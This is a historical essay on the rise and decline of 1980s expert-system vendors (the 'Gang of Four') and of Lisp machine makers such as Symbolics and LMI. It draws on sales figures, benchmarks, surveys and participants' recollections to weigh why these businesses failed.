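Four American companies led the trade in expert-system software in the mid-1980s: Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group. People in the business called them the "Gang of Four", after the Chinese politicians who fell from power in 1976. They all sold shells, which customers had to fill with their own rules, and none of them managed to live on shells for long. Phillips gives their position in 1986:

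| Company | Founded | Main shells | Money raised by 1986 | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 1979 | ART | $15 million | Lockheed, Ford |
| IntelliCorp | 1980 | KEE | $29 million | Public shareholders |
| Teknowledge | 1981 | M.1, S.1 | $17 million | General Motors, Procter & Gamble, NYNEX |
| Carnegie Group | 1983 | Knowledge Craft | $11 million | DEC, Texas Instruments, Boeing |

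Together they had raised $72 million. Sales of expert systems by all companies in 1985 came to about $74 million.

### The Gang of Four

Twenty people, including Feigenbaum and Lenat, founded Teknowledge, which at first mostly taught and consulted. Denny Brown, who worked there until 1987, recalled that up to 24 students at a time took its six-month course (transcript of a 2018 meeting of industry veterans, in the Computer History Museum's *AI*, 2018). In 1984 the company released M.1, a $12,000 shell for personal computers. Its salespeople, some of them straight from business school, demonstrated it to large corporations with a program that chose wine for a meal. S.1, a more powerful shell for workstations, was incompatible with M.1, so customers who outgrew the cheaper product had to rewrite their rules.

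Teknowledge sold shares to the public in March 1986 at 81 times its annualised earnings. In the second half of 1985, only a quarter of its sales had come from software and half from services. Cheap shells for personal computers, such as Paperback Software's VP-Expert at $99, then took customers from its M.1. In 1988 the company lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million. Brown, speaking from memory some thirty years later, put its revenue in the mid-1980s at about $25 million a year. If he was right, revenue had fallen steeply. Around the end of 1988 Teknowledge merged with American Cimflex, which sold computer systems to factories, and concentrated on consulting.

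IntelliCorp began as IntelliGenetics, which let biologists dial into a shared computer to analyse DNA. That market was small, and at the end of 1983 the company launched KEE, a general shell that cost $60,000. KEE ran on Lisp machines, which could cost another $100,000 each. IntelliCorp offered apprenticeships to teach customers how to build their own systems, but its own engineers built or worked closely on most of the successful ones.

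IntelliCorp had its last profitable year in 1989, when it made almost $1 million on revenue of $22 million. The next year it bought another company's tool, KAPPA, and began to emphasize KEE less. The change confused customers, and they stopped buying. In August 1991 the software company KnowledgeWare agreed to buy IntelliCorp for $34 million, but the deal collapsed that November after KnowledgeWare announced an unexpected loss. IntelliCorp survived by turning to software for running large businesses, and according to Senator it sold its assets in 2019.

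Inference introduced ART in 1984. The company's best-known customer, American Express, used ART to build the Authorizer's Assistant, a program that helped staff decide whether to approve card purchases. The first prototype had 520 rules and took six months to build. Phillips reports that productivity gains alone earned American Express a return of 45% to 67% a year on its investment.

In another session of the 2018 meeting, also in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), Brad Allen of Inference recalled that the company was taking in a million dollars a month almost as soon as it began to ship. He called this an illusion, because the buyers were early adopters exploring what the technology could do. After trying it, many decided that it was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves. *Addendum on Market Perception of Inference Corp* (1989), by the market-research firm INPUT,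 reports that Inference had 85 employees and about 300 client firms in April 1989. From 1988 to 1990 Inference's consultants brought in most of its revenue and all of its profit. The company later did well with call-centre software, took that business public in 1995 and moved ART into a separate company.

Four Carnegie Mellon scientists, including R1's designer, John McDermott, founded Carnegie Group. DEC, pleased with R1 (by then called XCON), paid $2 million for a tenth of the company in 1984. Other large companies also bought shares and commissioned projects. These projects kept Carnegie Group busy but left it little time to develop products for other customers. Custom projects made up 90% of its revenue in 1986 and still 70% around 1990.

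Carnegie Group also depended heavily on a few customers. In 1992 it lost its defence business, which had provided 40% of its revenue, and laid off a fifth of its staff. In 1996 a telephone company cancelled a contract worth another 30%. Carnegie Group still grew from about 175 employees in 1992 to 300 in 1998, when the British firm Logica bought it. Phillips gives the price as $35 million. Mark Fox, one of the founders, remembered it as about $15 million, and said it was low because the company had worked in too many unrelated fields.

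All four companies therefore became consultancies to some extent, although their investors had backed them as software companies. A software company can produce more copies of a program at almost no extra cost, while a consultancy has to hire more people to sell more work. Phillips writes that venture capitalists pressed the companies for more products, while customers needed consultants to get the existing products working.

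### Forecasts and sales

Forecasters in 1986 expected sales of expert systems to reach $800 million in 1990, about eleven times the 1985 figure. Their 1990 forecasts for AI as a whole ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. Phillips puts the actual revenue at around $400 million, but warns that reputable magazines printed very different figures for the same year. Totals for "AI" could also include Lisp machines, language software and government contracts. Senator's estimate of about $1 billion for 1985 refers to investment rather than sales.

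The closest thing to a measurement comes from Paul Harmon, who edited a monthly newsletter about the trade. In Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), Harmon estimated what American vendors had earned from tools for building expert systems, in millions of dollars:

| Type of tool | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tools for personal computers | 11 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
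| Mid-size tools for PCs and workstations | 22.5 | 23.5 | 30 |
| Mainframe tools | 11 | 22 | 40 |
| Tools written in Lisp | 20 | 22.5 | 20 |
| Tools for one kind of problem | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 67.5 | 80.5 | 108.5 |

These figures are rough. Harmon asked vendors about their sales, promised them anonymity, and adjusted the answers until they were roughly consistent. He did not believe any single number was correct. His article also gives a different figure for mid-size tools in 1989, about $30 million, which would raise that year's total to $87 million. Ovum, a London research firm, published an estimate about twice as high as Harmon's. But even after adding Harmon's allowance for consulting and doubling the result, 1989 sales were only about a quarter of the $800 million forecast for 1990.

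Harmon's figures also show that sales still rose by about a fifth in 1989, after the well-known companies had got into trouble. *Expert systems* (Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, 1988), an excerpt from an earlier Ovum report, described 1987 and 1988 as a terrible period in which all four had lost money and cut staff. The first crisis therefore arose because the companies had hired people and raised money for a market several times the size of the one they found, and because customers were moving to other vendors' products, rather than from a general fall in sales.

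Johnson and colleagues expected the market to grow by more than 30% a year well into the 1990s. Harmon wrote at the beginning of 1990 that the AI winter was over and that vendors with the right products would have several prosperous years. Both forecasts were reasonable because the weakest companies had already failed and customers were putting more systems into use. But the market did not grow into a large industry, and by 1995 most of the vendors they had considered promising had merged, changed their business or both.

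### What XCON saved and what it cost

XCON was the industry's standard example of success. It replaced a long process of reviewing and testing orders, and many articles credited it with cutting months from the delivery time of VAX computers. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. DEC had a reason to advertise these savings, because it also sold computers and software to people building expert systems.

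Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and supporting software of its internal expert systems. DEC's products kept changing, and Feigenbaum put the cost of keeping XCON alone up to date at $2.7 million a year in 1987, about 7% of the savings DEC announced. If each of the 59 staff cost $100,000 a year, maintaining all the systems would have cost $5.9 million, or about 15% of those savings. Even if DEC had exaggerated its savings by a factor of three, the real savings would still have covered this cost.

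Other companies could not count on the same result. DEC could spread the cost of maintaining its rules over many complicated orders. A company whose system saved it $1 million a year could afford fewer than ten specialists to maintain the rules, and they were hard to find.

New products made the work expensive, as an invented example shows. Suppose one rule puts a disk controller in the free slot nearest the processor. DEC then releases a cabinet in which only memory boards fit that slot. The old rule is still right for older cabinets, so an engineer keeps it and adds an exception that puts the controller in the second slot of the new cabinet. This works because XCON applies the more specific rule when both match.

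A few months later DEC introduces a network board that also needs the second slot, and another engineer writes a rule for it. Each rule is correct by itself. But if a customer orders both boards, the two rules assign them to the same slot, and neither rule is an exception to the other. The engineers will discover the conflict only if they test such an order or a customer places one.

XCON's first release had 480 rules, which form about 115,000 pairs, and doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The rules in most pairs are unrelated, but somebody has to know which ones do affect each other. Lenat told the 2018 meeting that this was one reason he had expected expert systems to run into trouble as they grew. In his view, adding a rule should not take longer because there are already many others. According to Software Memories' *AI memories*, a good shell could easily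 handle hundreds of rules, but thousands were a real test of its performance, and few systems had that many.

### Whether the systems failed technically

Some finished expert systems gave bad advice, but many worked well, which suggests that brittleness and the other limits of rules were not the main problem. In the second quarter of 1988, Ovum contacted 29 banks that were among the leaders in using expert systems and found working systems in 19 of them. A French bank had cut the time needed to decide on a small-business loan from ten days to an hour and a half. Security Pacific, a Californian bank, reported that its new system for detecting card fraud had prevented $144,000 in losses in one weekend. However, these banks were the most committed users, and companies are more likely to publicise a success than a failure.

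Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced by telephone an important group of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned by their owners, while about a third were thriving. The most important causes of the short lives of so many systems appeared to be managerial. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed. Gill concluded that failure to meet technical or economic goals did not explain the pattern.

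Gill's survey is good evidence against the view that companies dropped expert systems mainly because the programs gave wrong answers. It is weaker evidence against blaming the technology as a whole, because two of Gill's managerial causes are closely tied to how expert systems work. Losing the developers is a serious problem for a company if nobody else can safely change the rules. In that case, the cost of upkeep may reflect a technical fault, even if a survey records it as a staffing problem.

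Gill's survey also could provide little information about projects that companies gave up before they had a system to list in a catalogue. Johnson and colleagues thought that too many projects ended without producing anything useful. Companies abandon ordinary software too, so it is hard to tell how bad a survival rate of one third is without the rate for other programs of the same age.

### Shells, applications and company databases

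Phillips argues that the companies should have sold finished applications for particular industries. A bank that paid $60,000 for KEE got a program that contained no knowledge of banking. Feigenbaum made the same point in 2018: "We were selling reasoning, not answers." Lenat, who had advised Inference, said customers generally began by turning off ART's advanced features because they did not understand them.

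This explains why the four companies had to do so much consulting, but the companies that sold finished applications fared no better. Harmon wrote in 1990 that the early vendors of off-the-shelf expert systems had failed, although Syntelligence was still trying. Another of these vendors, Palladian, had sold a program that advised managers on factory operations. Carnegie Group bought it in 1987 for only $30,000, could not get it to work as it was, and rewrote it as a $4,000 product for personal computers. A finished application contained knowledge, but it still had to suit each customer's procedures and data.

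The most successful vendor in Harmon's survey for 1989 was Aion, which sold a shell that ran on the IBM mainframes where large companies kept their records. Customers could develop rules with the version for personal computers, then move them to the mainframe for many people to use at once. The Gang of Four had mostly begun with Lisp machines, which company computing departments did not know how to run. Herb Schorr, who had been at IBM, recalled that vendors kept offering him products that needed Lisp, but his programmers knew COBOL, the usual language for business software. When Feigenbaum tried to interest the computing department at Shell in IntelliCorp's software, its manager thought putting Lisp on the company's machines was crazy.

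INPUT interviewed ten organisations that used ART. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the product an average of 4.4 for overall satisfaction but only 3.1 for how well it worked with their other programs. Almost none of their expert systems stood alone, so programmers had to write extra code to fetch data from the company's databases. Built-in database connections were the missing feature that users wanted most. More than 70% of the applications were still in development. Ten customers are too few to represent the market, but these customers liked the product and still had trouble putting it to use.

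Some buyers may not have foreseen the problem. INPUT (1989) ranked the criteria customers had used to choose a product, and database access came only sixth. However, the ability to run on a mainframe came first, and customers wanted a mainframe partly to be close to the data.

Inference understood the need to move from Lisp to C but was slow to do it. It first tried to translate its product, ART, automatically, expecting this to take less than a year. The translation failed, and the company had to rebuild the product. The first version for IBM computers came out in 1988, two years late. Teknowledge had announced its move to C at the end of 1985, earlier than the other three companies, but it still got into trouble.

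Poor fit therefore explains quite well why Aion overtook the older companies, but not why Aion stayed fairly small. In 1992 it merged with its main competitor, the Artificial Intelligence Corporation, to form Trinzic. By the time Platinum Technology bought Trinzic in 1995, Trinzic had moved into data warehousing, which means collecting a company's records in one place for analysis. Even vendors whose products ran on the right hardware and connected well to databases did not find enough customers for expert systems alone.

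### Managers, knowledge and the relational database

Phillips also blames founders who came from universities and had little business experience. The wine demonstration and the turnover of executives support this. Fox said that he had to dismiss Carnegie Group's first outside chief executive for overspending while the company had millions of dollars in orders, though Phillips writes that the executive resigned. Feigenbaum and Brown counted five chief executives at IntelliCorp. Feigenbaum came to think that AI had been too unfamiliar in the early 1980s to attract the best managers.

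Harmon objected that the people who sold expert systems for personal computers and mainframes were not academics, yet their markets shrank at about the same time. Inexperience can explain why a particular company wasted money, but not why nobody else took over its customers and built a large business.

Haigh's comparison with relational databases strengthens this objection. A relational database stores records in tables, such as one for customers and another for orders, that people can combine to answer questions. It too began as a bold idea that many thought impractical. Researchers at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, built prototypes, and small companies with close ties to universities sold the early products. One of those companies, Oracle, became one of the world's most successful businesses. At the 2018 meeting, Haigh suggested that somebody was bound to get very rich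 from databases, no matter who ran the companies.

Haigh blames the shortage of skilled staff, since companies that had bought software to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain it. Expert systems were also harder to fill with information than databases. A company that bought a database already had its customer lists and orders, and its clerks added to them as part of their normal work, whereas a company that bought an expert-system shell had to start from nothing. When Feigenbaum asked the head of Fujitsu's laboratories in Japan what he should tell Americans about the company's experience with expert systems, the head replied that it was too hard to get the knowledge.

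Brown also said that database companies had a common language, SQL, whereas makers of shells had no standard for writing rules. A customer could not easily move its rules from one vendor's product to another's. But Brian McCune, who had co-founded another AI company, thought that standards usually come after a technology has succeeded. If so, the lack of a standard was more a result of the small market than a cause of it.

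The cost of obtaining knowledge and keeping it correct is the best single explanation for what happened to the industry. Because of it, shells needed consultants, systems could fail when their developers left, and a system written for one company was hard to sell to the next. It also explains why expert systems paid for themselves at DEC and American Express, where the same decision came up often enough to cover the expense. Poor database connections and bad management made things worse, especially for the first four companies. Cuts in military spending on AI also hurt them, since some had relied on government customers.

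Harmon was more pessimistic in 2018. He said there had never been enough demand for large expert systems, and that companies still weren't asking for them decades later. Several others at the meeting disagreed, and most of them had founded or worked for the companies whose failure they were explaining. But demand depends on price, and many more jobs would have been worth automating if building and maintaining the rules had cost a tenth as much.

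### Rules inside ordinary software

The technique outlived most of the companies. Senator writes that expert systems became part of more widespread products, such as Oracle and other databases that included rule processing as a feature. Feigenbaum remembered that some Oracle employees came to a tutorial he gave in the mid-1980s and said by the afternoon coffee break that they could put the whole thing inside their own system. A customer whose database could apply rules had less reason to buy a separate shell from an expert-systems company.

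Several old vendors found another market in business rules, the industry's term for policies a company has already written down, such as the conditions for approving a loan. Staff turn the company's manuals into if-then statements, and an inference engine applies them. Harmon, who described this market in 2018, had heard that the bank Wells Fargo once had 300 people working on such rules. This approach avoids the most expensive step in building an expert system, which is finding out how a specialist thinks. It also gives up much of the original ambition, since a loan manual does not contain an experienced banker's judgment.

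Senator tried to measure the rise and fall of expert systems by counting words in the titles of conference papers. The most useful counts come from the Innovative Applications of AI conference, which until 1997 accepted only papers about systems already in use:

| Year | Papers | "Expert" in title | "Knowledge" in title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
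| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

About half of the papers from 1989 to 1993 used one of the two words in their titles, and about a quarter did from 1994 to 1996, assuming no title contains both. The decline came several years after the first companies got into trouble, which fits Harmon's evidence that customers were still building systems in 1989.

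But a title is a poor guide to what a program contains. Senator counted 23 application papers at the main American AI conference in 1982, and only four had "expert" in the title. The preferred terms also changed. Harmon predicted in 1990 that "expert systems" would disappear within the year because "knowledge-based systems" was more accurate, and Johnson and colleagues had already noticed vendors avoiding both "AI" and "expert systems" because customers distrusted the words. The numbers are also small, so a few papers can change a year's result. Papers from a conference that chooses about twenty new systems a year cannot show how many old ones are still running, or how many databases apply rules without anyone calling them AI.

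Individual products give more direct evidence of survival. NASA wanted to use ART without a Lisp machine, so it wrote its own version, CLIPS, and licensed it cheaply. Phillips found CLIPS in wide use in 1999. Aion's shell passed from Trinzic to Platinum and then to Computer Associates, a company known for buying old software and continuing to charge for maintenance. Burt Grad, who moderated the 2018 meeting, said the shell was still on sale.

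## Lisp machine companies: Symbolics and its rivals

Expert-system shells such as KEE first ran on Lisp machines, workstations with processors and operating systems designed to run the programming language Lisp. John McCarthy had created Lisp in the late 1950s, and by the 1970s most American AI researchers programmed in it. Symbolics, the largest maker of these machines, sold more than $100 million worth of products in its 1986 financial year. Two years later its product sales had fallen by almost half, and in 1993 it filed for bankruptcy.

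### Why Lisp ran badly on shared computers

Lisp stores nearly everything, including programs, as lists. A list is a chain of cells, each holding two pointers, or memory addresses. One points to an item and the other to the rest of the list. The list (3 2 1) takes three cells, and a program can lengthen it at any time by adding another. This suits AI programs because programmers can seldom predict how large the data will grow, but storing data this way uses a lot of memory.

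Most serious users of Lisp ran it on DEC's PDP-10, which had 36-bit words and 18-bit addresses. A Lisp cell holds two addresses, so it fitted exactly into one word. But an 18-bit address can distinguish only 262,144 words, or about 1.2 megabytes. (*Symbolics, Inc.*, an MIT case study by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, gives 256 kilobytes, which counts each word as a single byte.) Bawden, Greenblatt and colleagues (1977) wrote in *LISP Machine Progress Report* that large programs such as the algebra program MACSYMA already had trouble fitting into this space. They expected future programs to need five or ten times as much.

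Lisp also has to check types while a program runs. A variable can hold a whole number and later a list, so before adding *x* and *y* the computer must check what they are. On an ordinary processor this takes extra instructions. A programmer can avoid them by declaring that *x* and *y* will always be whole numbers, but if the declaration is wrong, the program may produce nonsense instead of an error message.

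The third burden was recovering memory. Lisp programs constantly create new cells, and the programmer never has to free them. A routine called a garbage collector finds the cells that nothing points to any more and makes them available again. The usual collectors stopped the program while they worked.

Sharing a computer made Lisp programs slower. Dan Weinreb, who worked on Lisp machines at MIT and later at Symbolics, recalled that fifteen researchers at the university's AI laboratory shared a machine with a 1-megahertz processor and 2 megabytes of memory. A time-sharing system frees memory by moving a user's program to disk while the user is thinking, and bringing it back when the user types. Lisp programs were so large, and their users typed so often, that the disk could not keep up, and the computer spent much of its time moving programs in and out of memory.

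### The CADR and Tom Knight's factorial

In the summer of 1974 Tom Knight, Richard Greenblatt and Jack Holloway began designing a computer at MIT that would serve one person at a time. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid part of the cost. Their second version, the CADR, had 24-bit addresses, so a program could use 64 times as many words as on the PDP-10. The computers were too noisy to sit beside, so they were kept in a machine room, and a switch connected the screen and keyboard in each user's office to a free one. *Implementation of a List Processing Machine* (Knight 1979), a master's thesis supervised by Marvin Minsky, describes the hardware.

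Every word of the CADR's memory had four parts:

```
user's mark   list code   data type   address
1 bit         2 bits      5 bits      24 bits
```

Each item of data was stored with a tag that identified its type. When a program added two items, the processor checked their tags and chose the right kind of addition, or reported an error if one was a list. According to *Analysis of a Benchmark Suite to Evaluate Mixed Numeric and Symbolic Processing* (Ragharan and Galant, 1992), a later Symbolics model checked the tags in parallel with the operation, so the check added little or no time.

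The list code offset the extra memory that longer addresses required. Two 24-bit pointers with their tags needed two words, so a list of four items would have taken eight words, or 256 bits, compared with 144 bits on the PDP-10. But the rest of a list was usually stored in the next word of memory. The code could record this in two bits instead of using a second pointer, which cut the list to four words, or 128 bits.

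The CADR also made it practical to reclaim memory while a program was running. Its garbage collector moved objects still in use to a new region, a few at a time, and left a forwarding address at each old location. The program could come across an old address at any moment, so the computer had to check every pointer it fetched. The CADR had a circuit for this check, which would have taken extra instructions on an ordinary processor.

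Knight compared the two computers with a function that calculates factorials (4 factorial, for example, is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24). It can be written as:

```
(defun fact (n)
  (if (= n 1)
      1
      (* n (fact (- n 1)))))
```

If *n* is 1, the answer is 1. Otherwise the function calculates the factorial of *n* − 1 and multiplies it by *n*. These are the sizes of the compiled versions:

| Computer | Instructions | Bits per instruction | Total bits |
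|---|---|---|---|
| CADR | 10 | 16 | 160 |
| PDP-10 | 16 | 36 | 576 |

The multiplication shows where some of the difference came from. The PDP-10 fetched a number from memory, multiplied it, and called a routine to turn the result back into a Lisp object. The CADR did all this with one instruction. The PDP-10 version also worked only if the answer fit into one word, which 14 factorial does not, while the CADR switched to a longer format when a result was too big.

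Shorter instructions saved more space than having fewer of them. The PDP-10 used 1.6 times as many instructions as the CADR, and each was 2.25 times as long. The CADR's total leaves out at least two 32-bit words, which held a constant and a pointer to the function being called. Adding these gives 224 bits, well under half of the PDP-10's figure. The example compares only size, but smaller programs also ran faster because the computer had to fetch less from disk.

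### Stallman's and Weinreb's accounts of the split

In 1977 Bawden and colleagues estimated that a commercial version of MIT's Lisp machine would cost about $80,000. By 1980 other laboratories wanted the machine, but MIT was not a computer manufacturer. The machine's builders disagreed about how to run a company, so they founded two separate ones, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI).

Richard Stallman, a programmer at the laboratory who joined neither company, gave his version of events in *The Road to GNU* (Stallman, 1983). Greenblatt wanted a company that would grow slowly, avoid hype and take little outside investment. Colleagues objected that he lacked business experience, so he brought in Russell Noftsker, a former administrator of the laboratory. Noftsker and the others then dropped Greenblatt and formed Symbolics. Stallman called this a stab in the back. Symbolics hired so many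 people from the laboratory that it could no longer maintain its own computers.

For about a year the two companies and MIT shared their improvements to the software. On 16 March 1982, according to Stallman, Symbolics told the laboratory that it could keep using the company's improvements only if it did not pass them to LMI. Stallman responded by writing his own equivalents of Symbolics' new features, which LMI could use. He was still doing this in late 1983, when he announced that he would leave MIT to write GNU, a free replacement for the Unix operating system. He left in January 1984.

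In *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, Weinreb denied that anyone had betrayed Greenblatt. He wrote that a hardware company needs capital and that the others seriously doubted Greenblatt could run one. By his account, Symbolics took only four full-time people and one part-time person from the laboratory, and the same people would have left even if there had been a single company. He added that the new terms were part of the licence both companies had signed with MIT, and that LMI kept its own changes private too. Weinreb also said that Symbolics had caught Stallman reading its code, but Stallman wrote that he worked from its documentation.

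The two accounts agree on most of the events and differ mainly about motives. Weinreb's figure of five departures is more reliable than the larger numbers in some histories, because he names all the founders and says where each came from. But even five departures could have crippled the laboratory. Of the six people who signed the 1977 progress report, four helped found Symbolics and Greenblatt founded LMI. Stallman may therefore have been right about the damage, even if he was wrong to suspect that Symbolics intended it.

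### Lisp Machines Inc., Texas Instruments and Xerox

LMI built its machines by hand, selling about a dozen in its first year, at $100,000 each, and only 23 by the end of 1983. *CADR LISP Machine and CADR Processor*, a web article, estimates that Symbolics made about 100 of its first model, which was nearly identical to LMI's.

Greenblatt soon had to give up his plan to avoid outside money. Texas Instruments bought a quarter of LMI in 1983, and by the end of 1985 investors had put in $40 million, four times the company's 1984 sales. Phillips reports that LMI had 170 employees and had not made a profit since 1980. In 1986 the group behind its most promising software, a system for controlling industrial processes, left to start its own company. LMI filed for bankruptcy on 1 April 1987.

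Texas Instruments became a competitor in 1984, when it introduced its own machine, the Explorer. It had licensed the design from LMI after tiring of LMI's manufacturing problems. The next year it won a three-year, $42 million contract from the computer company Sperry, when the whole market for Lisp hardware was about $85 million. It also sold 400 machines to another MIT laboratory at prices that neither Symbolics nor LMI could match.

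Xerox, whose research centre had inspired much of MIT's design, sold the cheapest machines. In 1985 its two models cost $9,995 and $15,865. Phillips gives these shares of a market worth $200 million in 1986:

| Company | Share |
|---|---|
| Symbolics | 58% |
| LMI | 13% |
| Texas Instruments | 12% |
| Xerox | 9% |
| Others | 8% |

Xerox moved its AI business into a separate company in 1988 and closed that company in 1989. Texas Instruments discontinued the Explorer in 1991.

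### Symbolics from the first sale to bankruptcy

Symbolics began with $250,000, mostly from friends and relatives, and soon raised $1.5 million from venture capitalists. Its main product, the 3600, came out about a year late, but it was well engineered, and the company built 1,000 to 2,000 of them. Symbolics went public in November 1984. For several years its main difficulty was building machines quickly enough to fill its orders.

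Sales peaked in the 1986 financial year. Graylin and colleagues give the revenue from products and services, in millions of dollars:

| Financial year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 |

Income from services, such as training and consulting, doubled but replaced only about 28% of the lost product sales. Costs did not fall as quickly. *Re: Symbolics stock* (Horton, 1988), a message to several online newsgroups, reproduces much of a May 1988 news report by Glenn Zorpette. According to the report, Symbolics had lost money for six quarters in a row, including more than $25 million in the 1987 financial year.

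Falling prices were part of the problem. The price of a Symbolics machine dropped from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, so the company had to sell three and a half machines to bring in as much as one had before. Phillips writes that by 1987 everyone who wanted a Lisp machine already had one.

In December 1986 the board hired Brian Sear as chief operating officer. Sear cut staff and research. To compete with Sun Microsystems, which made general-purpose workstations, he wanted to market more broadly and sell software separately from hardware. Noftsker, the chairman and chief executive, wanted to concentrate on expensive machines for Lisp specialists, and the engineers sided with him. The board grew tired of the argument, and both men left in January 1988. Graylin and colleagues write that the board forced them out (misprinting the year as 1998), while Phillips says they resigned.

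Symbolics had once employed more than 1,000 people. Jay Wurts, the next chief executive, cut the number to 450. The company put its processor on a single chip, the Ivory, and sold it on boards that customers could add to a Macintosh or a Sun. It became profitable again, but it was still paying for offices in Massachusetts and Los Angeles that it could not sublet, on ten-year leases signed in 1986. *The Lisp Machine*, a draft by a Symbolics employee (Withington, 1991), says the company was about one-sixth of its former size by July 1991. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 1993.

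### A Symbolics machine and a Sun in 1987

In 1988 Symbolics's 3600 series cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while Sun's machines started at $14,000. Graylin and colleagues judge that even the $14,000 Sun could run Lisp well enough for writing programs. A customer could buy two of them for the price of the cheapest Symbolics machine and have $8,000 left for software.

The usual way to compare the speed of Lisp systems was a set of small test programs from Gabriel, in *Performance and Evaluation of LISP Systems*, the report of a Stanford study that ran from 1981 to 1984. GigaMos Systems, which had bought what remained of LMI, collected results for several computers in an internal table, *Gabriel Benchmarks*, around December 1987. These are some of the times in seconds, with the 3600 in its faster version:

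| Test | Symbolics 3600 | TI Explorer II | Sun 3/260 | Sun 4/260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyer (proves a theorem) | 9.40 | 6.03 | 6.58 | 3.40 |
| Browse (searches for patterns) | 21.43 | 12.60 | 22.1 | 5.09 |
| Traverse (follows links in a network) | 35.34 | 35.02 | 25.24 | 6.51 |
| Deriv (differentiates an expression) | 3.79 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.16 |
| Triang (solves a peg puzzle) | 116.99 | 80.99 | 71.83 | 28.14 |
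| FFT (numerical calculation) | 3.87 | not given | 69.46 | not given |

On the first five tests, the Sun 4 was roughly three to five times as fast as the Symbolics machine. The Sun 3 was also faster than the Symbolics machine on four of them and about equal on Browse. But on the numerical test, the Symbolics machine was about 18 times as fast as the Sun 3.

The comparison favours the Suns, because their programs contained full declarations and could skip many of the type checks that the Lisp machines always made. GigaMos Systems expected the Suns to be several times slower than the Explorer II under equal conditions, but it was developing its own Lisp processor and so had a motive to think so. If the checks had doubled the Suns' times, the Sun 3 would have lost all five symbolic tests to the Symbolics machine, but the Sun 4 would still have won all five. Against the Explorer II, the Sun 4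 would have been faster on three tests and slightly slower on Boyer and Deriv.

Small tests also do not measure much of what customers paid for. Sims (1988), in *Re: Gabriel benchmark results*, warned other Lisp users that such figures gave only a rough idea of performance. The tests did not measure how quickly a programmer could find a mistake, and quick debugging was one of the Lisp machine's best features. Noftsker, who was selling Symbolics machines, said a programmer could be ten times as productive on one as on a DEC VAX. In 1988 Zorpette still considered the best Lisp machines faster than workstations, and in 1991 Withington maintained that they were often better at demanding applications.

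The 3600 was an old design by 1987, but Symbolics was still selling it. The $14,000 Sun was a basic model, not one of the two in the table, so these figures do not give an exact ratio of speed to price. They do show that special hardware no longer guaranteed a large lead in speed, although Symbolics still charged a premium for it.

### How ordinary processors caught up

Better compilers removed much of the need for special circuits. One method stored a value's type in the last two bits of its word. Whole numbers had zeros there, so the computer stored each one as four times its value. To add 5 and 3, it added 20 and 12 and got 32, which stands for 8. Ordinary addition therefore gave the right answer, and the computer only had to check that the last two bits of both numbers were zero. Sun's new processor had instructions that made this check during the addition, so a general-purpose chip now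 offered one of the Lisp machine's advantages.

Sun could also spread its costs over many more machines. If a new processor costs $10 million to design, a company that sells 2,000 computers has to add $5,000 to the price of each, while a company that sells 100,000 has to add only $100. Symbolics could not afford the newest chip technology and, as Withington explains, always remained a few generations behind. David Moon, one of its main engineers, later said that selling 3,000 machines a year had been ceasing to count as a big success.

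Lisp machines faced obstacles besides price, as the cheaper models of 1988 showed. That March, Texas Instruments introduced the microExplorer, a Macintosh with a Lisp processor on an extra board, for $15,000 to $25,000. It ran Lisp faster than general-purpose workstations at a similar price, but the company gave up the Explorer line three years later. By then a workstation could run many Unix programs as well as Lisp. Most customers wanted one computer for all their work, and companies selling finished Lisp programs wanted them to run on computers their customers already owned.

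Weinreb thought that this second group of customers had been the key to lasting success. Symbolics sold well to people who wrote Lisp programs, but there were few of them, so it hoped that other companies would write applications and sell them with its machines. Only one, the design-software company ICAD, ever made a product that ran exclusively on Symbolics machines.

### AI demand, defence money and management

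Weinreb also blamed a reaction against AI around 1988, because many customers had bought Symbolics machines to build expert systems. The reaction must have hurt Symbolics, since the leading expert-system companies were losing money and moving their products away from Lisp. But weaker demand for expert systems cannot explain the whole collapse. Paul Harmon estimated that sales of expert-system tools, even those written in Lisp, were still rising in 1989. Customers no longer needed a Lisp machine to run these tools.

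Graylin and colleagues emphasise a link between the fall in sales and the end of the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", the American missile-defence programme. Noftsker had told them that researchers funded by the programme bought many of the machines. The dates do not fit, because the programme lasted until 1993. Weinreb doubted the connection and said that the money had come from DARPA, which cut its AI funding in the late 1980s. His account is more plausible, since DARPA had supported the Lisp machine from the beginning and paid for research at many of the laboratories that bought it. But neither account gives the share of sales that depended on military money, so the size of the effect is unknown.

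Management made Symbolics' position worse. In 1987 the company spent about twice the industry average on research and development. Its engineers designed their own monitors and laser printers, and Moon admitted that other companies later did this better and more cheaply. Its next generation of machines was about two years late, while Sun was improving quickly. By 1986 some customers wanted Symbolics' software but not its hardware, yet the company did not fully commit to selling software until 1993.

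Weinreb, who left in 1988, said the company believed its own dogma and that colleagues thought anyone who questioned the need for special hardware "just didn't get it". The board also made mistakes. To save money, it delayed work on a single-chip processor and cancelled a project with Intel that would have let customers run finished programs on cheap computers. The two projects were among the company's best chances of competing on price.

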